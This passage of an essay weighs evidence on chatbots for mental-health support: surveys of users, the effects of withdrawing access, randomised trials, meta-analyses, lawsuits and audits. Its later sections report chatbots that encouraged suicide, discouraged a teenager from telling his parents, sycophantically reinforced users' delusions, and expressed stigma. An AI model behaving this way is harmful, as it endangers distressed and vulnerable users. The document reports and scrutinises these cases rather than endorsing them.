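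A company sets one rule for many people, so it needs to know how common each alternative is. Suppose a refusal leads some people in Maya's position to ring a friend and leaves the rest with nothing. If 30 in 100 ring a friend, average distress at breakfast is 5.8, compared with 5 if they had used the chatbot. If 60 do, the average is 4.6, but the other 40 are still worse off. With these numbers, the refusal reduces average distress only if more than half ring a friend.

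Most restrictions remove one product or one kind of answer and leave other companies' chatbots unchanged, so anyone judging a limit on ChatGPT has to count other chatbots, including less careful ones, among the alternatives. This complicates the baseline, which is supposed to describe life without the AI.

### How many people have other help

Half of American adults who need mental-health services never receive any treatment, according to earlier research cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* reports that nearly the same share of people who could benefit from therapy lack access to it. The two figures measure different things, since some people who could get treatment don't want it. Either way, a large part of the population goes without therapy, so for them a therapist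 is the wrong baseline for judging a chatbot.

The baseline for chatbot users is better than the national figure suggests, because many of them have already been in treatment. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel, of whom 638 used AI for their mental health at least once a week. About 27 per cent of these weekly users were seeing a professional at the time, 53 per cent had done so in the past and 20 per cent never had. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) recruited 276 users from the general public in Belgium, of whom 42 per cent were in treatment and another 40 per cent had been in the past.

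*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university clinic. About 30 per cent said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and the share was nearly the same among patients who had never had therapy, had finished it or were currently in it.

All three samples probably overstate how much care users have. The American survey's invitation mentioned seeking help for mental health, the Belgian researchers recruited partly at lectures and through LinkedIn, and the German study included only people who had reached a clinic. These methods are likely to miss people who need help but never look for it.

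Friends and family are the more common alternative. About 60 per cent of Ueda and colleagues' respondents said they usually turn to family, nearly as many named friends, and 13 per cent said they turned to no one. Respondents without a close confidant were no more likely than others to use AI for support, which is evidence against the idea that most chatbot users have nobody to talk to.

When a teenager can't use a chatbot, the people who could help may not know that she needs it. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2 per cent of American adolescents use chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed, and that most don't tell their parents. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly 3 per cent of adolescents in England had used one for mental-health support, with much higher use among marginalised and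 vulnerable young people. If a chatbot refuses to help a 15-year-old who has told nobody else, her parents can help only if she then tells them.

### Why people in a crisis chose a chatbot

People who have a therapist may still be unable to reach one at one in the morning. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental-health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the 53 said they had no professional or peer available at the time, and some of these had a regular therapist. One clinician pointed out that crises can happen outside office hours, and the researchers cite evidence that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m.

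Others had someone to turn to and chose not to. A third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone. One respondent was in distress about being LGBTQ and had not come out to family or friends. Another was having problems with her boyfriend, who was her only support. Conflict with someone close was the most common trigger, at 40 per cent, so people often could not turn to the person they would normally confide in. More than half of the 53 had never tried a helpline.

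The accounts show that some people would realistically have no help without the chatbot, but they can't show how many. The researchers recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and included only people who had used AI in a crisis, which excluded anyone who had turned only to other people. Only four of the 53 respondents described active suicidal thoughts as their reason for turning to the chatbot, so the sample provides little evidence about the group that most worries legislators.

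This sample also seems to over-represent satisfied users. Nearly 80 per cent were satisfied with the conversation, whereas in the German clinic 82 of the 121 patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful. The German sample has the opposite bias, because people whom a chatbot helped enough might never have gone to the clinic.

### Whether chatbots replace human help or lead to it

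After the conversation, 20 per cent of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to a friend or relative. Another 22 per cent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and none called a helpline. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge until they could ring their regular therapist in the morning. The researchers think chatbots should aim to be such a bridge and prepare users to approach another person. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people would presumably have sought help anyway.

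Ueda and colleagues asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they now saw one more or less often than before they started using AI.

| Group | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| In treatment now (172) | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| In treatment only in the past (339) | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 51% | 37% | 12% |

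The difference between current and former patients partly comes from how the groups are defined, since anyone who gave up therapy, for whatever reason, counts as a former patient. It therefore doesn't show that AI encourages current patients to see their therapist and keeps former patients away. A man whose insurance ran out in March and who started talking to ChatGPT in April might well answer "less often", although ChatGPT had nothing to do with it. The question also left out AI users who had never seen a professional. Some of them may have booked a first appointment because a chatbot suggested it, and others may have put one off because they had the chatbot.

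Researchers have to take AI away at random to find out what people do without it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* stated that no study had examined what happens when users stop using AI. In November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) reported a trial that did. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty products.

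The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. About 8 per cent of those who described how their social lives had changed said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change measurably. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, though by then a third of the one-day group and a quarter of the two-week group had dropped out.

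This is the best evidence that AI displaces some human contact and that people return to each other when they lose access to it. It is doubtful how far this applies to Maya, because the participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and practical tasks, only about 3 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and all of them had been willing to give it up for $40 a week. The trial also removed nearly every assistant at once. A restriction on one chatbot leaves the others available, so it should lead fewer people to turn to their friends.

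Companion chatbots may displace more human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The study did not assign anyone to use the product, so a bereavement or a move to a new city could have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

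### Whether state bans change behaviour

Because the Illinois act penalises only those who offer AI therapy, residents can still ask a chatbot for help, as Popular Science predicted in its headline. The surveys above do not show whether fewer of them do so. Ueda and colleagues surveyed Americans nearly three months after the act took effect but did not compare states. A useful study would track both chatbot conversations and visits to therapists in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without a ban, from before August 2025 onwards.

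The act's effect may be small, because it bears most heavily on purpose-built chatbots and few people in these surveys used one. Among Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, 68 per cent chose ChatGPT, as did 87 per cent of the Belgian public sample. In the German clinic, only a handful of patients named a product designed for mental health. A ban that leaves ChatGPT running therefore changes little for most current users, which limits both the harm it can prevent and the help it can take away. Its larger effect may be on people who would have used a tested product that no company now offers them.

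### What happened when companies withdrew access

Companies have several times removed or changed a chatbot that people depended on. In the earliest well-studied case, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika in February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide, including adults. Chatbots that had played users' partners for months began answering their advances with "let's change the subject".

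De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. This sixfold increase overstates the change in mood, because people were posting more in general, which also raised positive posts from 24 a day to 60. The negative share of posts rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. It barely moved over the same weeks of 2022.

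Some of the posts were alarming enough that moderators put up links to suicide-prevention lines. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. In the posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected, that would be about 4 posts before the change and 63 after it. In late March the company let earlier users restore their old Replika. The data stop in February, so they can't show whether people recovered before the restoration or whether it helped.

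Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes its age checks as weak and notes anecdotal reports that young people still get in, so some of the minors it meant to exclude probably kept their access. Others lost it, and *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users found the loss highly distressing. In user accounts collected for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), people accepted limits on sexual material but objected that a total ban also removed comfort and creative play. These accounts explain the objection well but don't show whether the teenagers later found other company, moved to another app or slept better.

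OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a warm manner, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought the model back after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Companies routinely replace old models, but OpenAI had also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) classified 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that users valued relationships built over long use and doubted that the replacement was adequate. Users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote about the model as if it had died, and one regretted not having had the chance to say goodbye.

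None of that measures users' health after they lost the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reported no known earlier published study that tested the campaign's claims, and it compared models rather than users before and after the loss.

The broadest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who compiled 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026 and compared language on Reddit before and after them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The increases were generally larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. For several of these outcomes, they were also larger when the company gave users little help with the transition.

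Two features of the study call for caution. It tracked communities, so some of the rise may come from upset people posting more while contented ones stayed silent. Also, if a change did not remove the companion completely, the researchers included it only if a negative reaction had already been documented. That makes sense for studying what makes a disruption worse, but the average effect therefore describes changes already known to have upset people.

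### What distress at the loss means

Even if the distress was real and widespread, it is ambiguous evidence about the product. A patient will grieve when a good therapist retires, but a smoker who runs out of cigarettes will also be miserable. Replika users in one of De Freitas and colleagues' surveys expected to mourn their chatbot more than any other product they were asked about, though less than a pet. This shows that they were attached to the chatbot, but not whether the attachment was good for them.

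Following former users for longer would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they are worse off a year later than similar people who kept access, they have probably lost something that helped them. If they are better off, the early distress looks more like withdrawal from a dependence. A few weeks of forum posts are consistent with both explanations. Some people will have been both helped and dependent, like the woman described earlier, whose chatbot deepened her gloom over the months but twice talked her out of an overdose.

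Even if users were shown to be dependent on a chatbot, cutting them off suddenly could still be unsafe. Doctors reduce some sedatives gradually because stopping at once can be dangerous, even for a patient who would be better off without them. Only existing users experience the distress of withdrawal. An age gate in place from a product's first day would cause none of this distress, although it could still deny teenagers a benefit for as long as it stayed in place. Evidence from Replika or GPT-4o is therefore a better guide to how a company should take a chatbot away than to whether it should have offered one.

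### The baseline as a policy choice

Sherry Turkle, who writes about people's relationships with technology, objects to treating the baseline as simply a fact for surveys and trials to discover. In her contribution to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' publication, she responds to colleagues who say chatbots are needed because "there are no people for these jobs". She argues that the shortage is partly a result of how society spends its money, and that the resources now going into AI could train many professionals and rebuild community spaces. By her argument, a chatbot looks good compared with nothing only because people chose not to fund the alternatives.

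One reply is that Maya needs help tonight, and training a therapist takes years. Blocking her chatbot does not give clinics more money. The survey researcher interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) takes roughly this view, suggesting that AI may help fill the gap left by rising need and too few clinicians, provided its advice is sound.

Both points can be right because they concern different decisions. Turkle's comparison is the right one for a legislature choosing between funding software and funding therapists. A company deciding what its chatbot should say at one in the morning cannot change how many therapists are available. The reply becomes weaker if people repeat it every year, since cheap chatbots could reduce the pressure to pay for anything better. A legislature could address that worry by funding care first and tightening the restriction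 as places open up.

More therapists would still not reach everyone. Many people in Ajmani and colleagues' study turned to AI because they feared judgement or did not want to be a burden, and a shorter waiting list would not have changed that. Turkle would answer that intimacy requires vulnerability, so a tool that lets people avoid being vulnerable leaves them no better prepared for human relationships. One of the advocates in the study, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, similarly said that human connection is more worthwhile because it is harder than turning to ChatGPT. That may be good advice for the longer term, but it doesn't settle what a frightened person should be able to use when they need help immediately.

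## What the evidence shows about benefit

The best way to measure how much a chatbot helps, compared with what people would otherwise do, is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the chatbot or a comparison group. The measured benefit depends on what the comparison group receives, so the same chatbot can look impressive in one trial and useless in another.

### The Therabot trial

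Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a Dartmouth chatbot built for mental health treatment, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Therabot uses generative AI to compose its replies instead of choosing them from a script. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

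The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22, so the waiting-list group improved more than half as much as Therabot's users. The difference of 3.7 points is still large for a psychological treatment.

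Some of that difference may come from the waiting list, because people who expect treatment in two months may put off looking for other help. Therabot users also knew they were getting treatment and rated their own symptoms, so hope could have improved their scores.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the researchers' three explanations for the result: Therabot drew on established therapies, users could reach it at any hour, and generative AI allowed open-ended conversation. People on the waiting list had none of these, so the trial can't show which mattered.

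The Therabot trial also tested a chatbot under human supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Nobody knows how those 28 conversations would have gone without supervision.

The university's publicity went somewhat beyond the trial's evidence. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes some participants as diagnosed with an eating disorder, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that this group was at raised risk and had no established disorder. Dartmouth also reported that users trusted Therabot and could communicate with it about as well as with a mental-health professional. Because no therapist treated anyone in the trial, this describes how the conversations felt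 to users and doesn't show that Therabot works as well as therapy.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

A longer trial, published in JAMA Network Open in late 2026, found no benefit. Gallagher reports that Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, a maternal-health chatbot, and were paid 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45. The other half joined a children's book club that sent them a book every month.

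After a year, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for depression ran from 1.05 points better to 0.59 points worse, so an average benefit of much more than one point is unlikely.

These participants had little room to improve because their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3. Someone who scores 3 cannot improve by the 3.7 points that separated the two groups in the Therabot trial. Rosie also had a different purpose from Therabot. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, which reports an earlier pilot, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The larger trial is therefore weak evidence about therapy chatbots, but better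 evidence against the idea that constant access to health information will, by itself, protect the mental health of people who are mostly well.

The book club may also have helped its members, because they could have contact with study staff. Norell and colleagues thought this might have narrowed the difference between the groups.

One result suggested harm. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported pregnancy complications at a 40 per cent higher rate, with an interval from 2 to 92 per cent. The difference did not appear in the analyses that followed participants over time. The researchers treated the result as a reason for further study and suggested that it might be due to chance or to users becoming more aware of symptoms.

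### What the pooled trials show

The newest meta-analysis, in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, combines the results of 20 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, a summary by the physician Yesil (2026), reports that depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with the chatbots than in the comparison groups. That is roughly one point on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, in a sample whose scores have a standard deviation of about 5.

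Even this small effect is uncertain. The interval ran from 0.02 to 0.41, but a more cautious calculation, which allows for how much the trials differ, widened it to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14, and its interval included zero under the standard method. The reviewers judged only two of the 20 trials to be at low risk of bias. They judged 14 to be at high risk, meaning that flaws in how researchers ran or reported them could have distorted the results.

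Few of the trials followed people beyond three months, and they reported little about safety. The lack of safety data is important for judging restrictions, because a small average benefit can hide harm to some users. Yesil's title correctly says that the trials have not proved the benefit, but they have not ruled it out either.

Reviews with different selection rules have found larger effects on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies, but almost none on anxiety. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* found an effect of 0.36 on depression. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an effect of 0.46 across 11 trials, with an interval that included zero. It estimated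 that the true effect in a new setting could range from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58.

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of such reviews, found that many of them drew on the same studies, so these reviews may not be separate confirmations of one finding. It also found that some reviews contradicted each other even though their studies overlapped heavily.

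### What each comparison can show

Pooling also combines trials that compare chatbots with different alternatives. A trial in which a chatbot does better than a waiting list shows that it is better than doing nothing, but not how it compares with Maya's other alternatives.

| Comparison group | What a better result for the chatbot would show | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | It helps more than the passage of time | Someone who would otherwise do nothing |
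| Usual care | It adds something to ordinary services | A patient already in the health system |
| Another app | The feature that differs between the apps is useful | Someone who could switch products |
| Human therapist | It could replace that form of therapy | Someone who could get an appointment |

The largest comparison with human therapy comes from Israel. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai (a purpose-built chatbot), weekly group therapy or a waiting list, as reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*. A second paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, reports almost the same results for 995 students. The two papers appear to describe the same trial, so they shouldn't count as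 two successes.

Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, but more than half of its advantage of about two points came from students in group therapy getting worse. On the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, the average score fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai. It rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. Group therapy did no better than the waiting list, so it was an easy standard to beat. Each therapy group had about 20 students and one psychologist and met for 90 minutes a week, whereas Kai was available all day. The trial doesn't show that Kai could replace individual therapy.

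On depression, students who used Kai did 1.91 points better than those on the waiting list, but not clearly better than those in group therapy. Among students who began above the usual clinical cut-off, 46.5 per cent of Kai's users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 26.4 per cent in group therapy and 14.1 per cent on the waiting list. Three months later, the figures were 51, 38 and 37 per cent, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. By then, more than a third of the students had left the study.

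HCPLive notes that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. An assistant with no link to the company randomised the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which. These precautions limit the researchers' influence on the result, but they can't stop students from rating themselves more favourably because they like the product.

In this trial, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.92 points among the loneliest students and by 1.14 among the least lonely. If that holds elsewhere, the loneliest people lose the most when a restriction makes a chatbot like Kai unavailable. Shoshani and colleagues think the lonely students improved more because they used Kai more, about two hours a week compared with one. But the students chose how much to use it, and those who felt better may have kept using it for that reason. Similarly, the heaviest users in the Rosie trial had higher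 anxiety scores, but that doesn't show that Rosie made them anxious.

A trial in London came closest to testing a chatbot as an addition to ordinary services. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers offered Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. They invited 625 people, randomised 76 and lost touch with 30 of those. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. So few people remained that the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. The low uptake may mean that many of these patients don't want a chatbot, though some may only have been unwilling to join a study.

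Comparing two versions of an app can isolate what generative AI adds. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches self-help techniques. For two weeks, 81 people used a version with generative elements and 79 used one that followed fixed rules, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. Two weeks is too short to reveal much about depression. Yesil reports that across the trials in the newest meta-analysis, generative chatbots held users' attention better than rule-based ones and showed more empathy, but it was unclear whether the generative part improved symptoms. If scripted chatbots work just as well, users would lose little if only generative ones were restricted.

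### Why results for Therabot do not carry over to ChatGPT

Nearly all the trials above tested systems other than the general-purpose chatbots that most people use. Kai, for example, begins by assessing the user's difficulties, draws up a plan from a library of established exercises, and prompts the user every morning and evening. It also refuses to give a diagnosis. Someone who opens ChatGPT at one in the morning gets no assessment or plan, and can spend four hours asking it about the same argument with a boyfriend.

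The Therabot researchers drew this distinction themselves, writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). General-purpose chatbots could still turn out to be as good as purpose-built products or better, since they often run on newer and more capable models, but the trials of purpose-built products don't show whether they are.

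In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to use a therapy chatbot, use ChatGPT or only fill in questionnaires. The therapy chatbot's users had slightly better depression and anxiety scores, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from either product, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy chatbot or that both are useless.

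The Illinois act fits the evidence poorly because it places the heaviest restrictions on the type of chatbot with the better evidence of benefit.

### Why the trials say little about crises

Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, along with anyone already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. It would be hard to justify putting a suicidal student on a waiting list for an experiment, but the exclusions mean the trial measured whether a chatbot helps mildly distressed people over three months. A chatbot could be good at that and still be bad at keeping someone safe for the next hour.

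Some participants may still have become suicidal during the study. If they did, Kai's software would have given them contact details for a crisis line and alerted a licensed clinician, who could contact them. A good safety record under those conditions would be weak evidence that an unmonitored chatbot is safe.

The trials described here were also small, with at most a few hundred people per group. Suppose that 1 per cent of a group of distressed people would attempt suicide within a year, and that a chatbot reduced this to 0.8 per cent. A trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. These trials therefore could not have detected an effect of this size, whether the chatbots prevented suicide attempts or caused them.

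### The survey of Replika users

There are no trials with suicidal users, so defenders of access often cite a survey. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. About 30 of them (3 per cent) said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

Those 30 answers deserve to be taken seriously, but they are people's beliefs about what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal thoughts often subside within hours or days, and someone who was talking to a chatbot at the time may give it the credit. The survey had no comparison group to show how often such thoughts passed without Replika.

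The sample is also biased towards positive reports, because it consisted of people who used Replika and agreed to answer questions about it. It probably left out students who deleted the app after a frightening conversation, and it could not include any who had died. Bernaerts and colleagues acknowledge similar problems in their Belgian survey. They recruited people who were already using chatbots for support, set no fixed period for them to recall, and asked few detailed questions about bad experiences.

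The figure of 3 per cent could also be too low for the purpose. It is a share of all the students surveyed, many of whom may never have had suicidal thoughts while using Replika. The share reporting help would be higher among those who had. Neither share can be transferred to another product, so applying 3 per cent to the million or more people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week would not give a meaningful estimate of how many it saves.

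### Where the figure of 16 per cent comes from

Critics of AI therapy also often cite the figure that only 16 per cent of chatbots built on large language models have been rigorously tested for effectiveness. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) traces this version of the claim to the opening of a preprint that Suhas BN and colleagues posted in April 2026. The number matches one in a 2025 World Psychiatry review by Hua and colleagues, which is very probably the original source.

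Hua and colleagues sorted 160 papers on mental-health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 by stage of testing. Among the papers on chatbots built on large language models, 16 per cent tested clinical efficacy, meaning whether symptoms improved, and 77 per cent were at an early stage of validation.

The figure therefore counts papers rather than available products, so it may include one chatbot ten times and omit a popular one. Most of the papers in the other 84 per cent weren't designed to measure symptoms, so that share doesn't mean the chatbots failed a test. The count also excludes the Therabot and Kai results, which appeared later. But calling the 16 per cent "rigorous" overstates their quality, because a study can test efficacy badly, as most of the trials in the newest meta-analysis seem to have done.

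### What a defender of access may claim

A defender of access may say that two purpose-built chatbots, Therabot and Kai, reduced depression over one to three months compared with a waiting list. The benefit across all trials of generative AI is probably small, but it could matter for someone who would otherwise get no help. It is therefore reasonable to argue that a ban covering tested products deprives some people of a benefit, and that lonely people may lose the most. The risk-risk argument needs a premise like this, and the trials give that premise some support for adults with mild or moderate symptoms.

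The evidence does not establish that chatbots work as well as therapists, because the one large comparison used big weekly groups that did not reduce anxiety. Therabot's results are not evidence that ChatGPT helps, and there is no trial evidence that any chatbot prevents suicide. The benefit a suicidal person loses when a general-purpose chatbot refuses to help might be large, zero or negative, so the case for access has to rest on users' own accounts and on judgements about what they would do instead.

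## What the evidence shows about harm

The case for restriction also began with individual accounts, many of them from bereaved parents. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the deaths that led to calls for regulation. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot that discussed suicide with him at length and never encouraged him to speak to his family or a professional. In 2025, a 16-year-old died after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

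### Deaths and delusions in lawsuits and case reports

By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and died in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father says that ChatGPT led the boy to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer.

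Other plaintiffs allege different harms. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

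These are allegations, and the number of suits is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed the Habib family's case together with two others. Lawyers also have good reason to pick the cases with the most damning conversations.

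A chat log can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what the user would have done without it. A court may decide that question in a particular case, but the verdict could also depend on other issues, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. If the court agrees, some families could lose claims even if ChatGPT contributed to a death. If a family wins, the verdict will show that ChatGPT contributed to one death, but not how often that happens.

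The reported delusions at least have a plausible mechanism. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user takes this as outside confirmation. The user then states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, agrees again. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis in this way over days or weeks, so a reviewer reading one reply at a time may see nothing wrong.

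*Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a Stanford policy brief by researchers from several institutions, reports on the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained a lot of flattery, and most of the people whose delusions had spiralled believed the chatbot was sentient. Logs are better evidence than memories because they show the order of events. But the researchers studied only people who reported harm, so the logs can't show how many others had similar conversations without being harmed.

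Reviews of such cases need careful reading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) describes itself as a case-based synthesis, but its "Case 8" is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and its "Case 9" is a conceptual article. Some reports also concern chatbots that gave too little help. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (2026), three patients at a Nigerian clinic said their suicidal thoughts worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them.

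### The review of 119 papers

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, August 2026) is the widest survey of this research. It sorts 119 papers by topic and by the kind of evidence they offer.

| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion | Speculative |
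| Use for mental-health support | 29 | Tests with invented messages (18 papers) | Bad replies occur, but their effect on users is unknown |
| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | Surveys, interviews and three experiments | The best-supported harm |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | One-off studies of correlation (19 papers) | It accompanies depression and loneliness, but the cause is unclear |
| Delusions | 7 | Argument and opinion (6 papers) | Largely speculative |

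The review lists 22 kinds of harm, all of them ideas raised in the 32 papers in the first row, which present no new data. Poor data security is mentioned most often, in 13 papers, and nine mention suicide risk and other severe cases. Only one mentions that a sudden shutdown could leave dependent users without support, a harm that a restriction can itself cause.

Diel and colleagues say it is still unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. The harm with the best evidence is a decline in thinking skills after people hand mental tasks to a chatbot, which is not the harm that most worries legislators. The reviewers deliberately excluded papers on benefits and warn readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits.

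### Audits of what chatbots reply

Most of the direct evidence on unsafe replies comes from audits, in which researchers send a chatbot invented messages and grade its answers. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) listed 17 features of good care drawn from ten professional guidance documents, then tested whether models such as GPT-4o met some of these standards. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental-health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, and larger and newer models had the same faults. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models should not replace therapists.

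That audit is now mainly of historical interest. Moore and colleagues specified that its findings apply to systems like those of April 2025, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots gave an adequate reply to a suicidal crisis. The same caution applies to it, because the studies it covers mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier.

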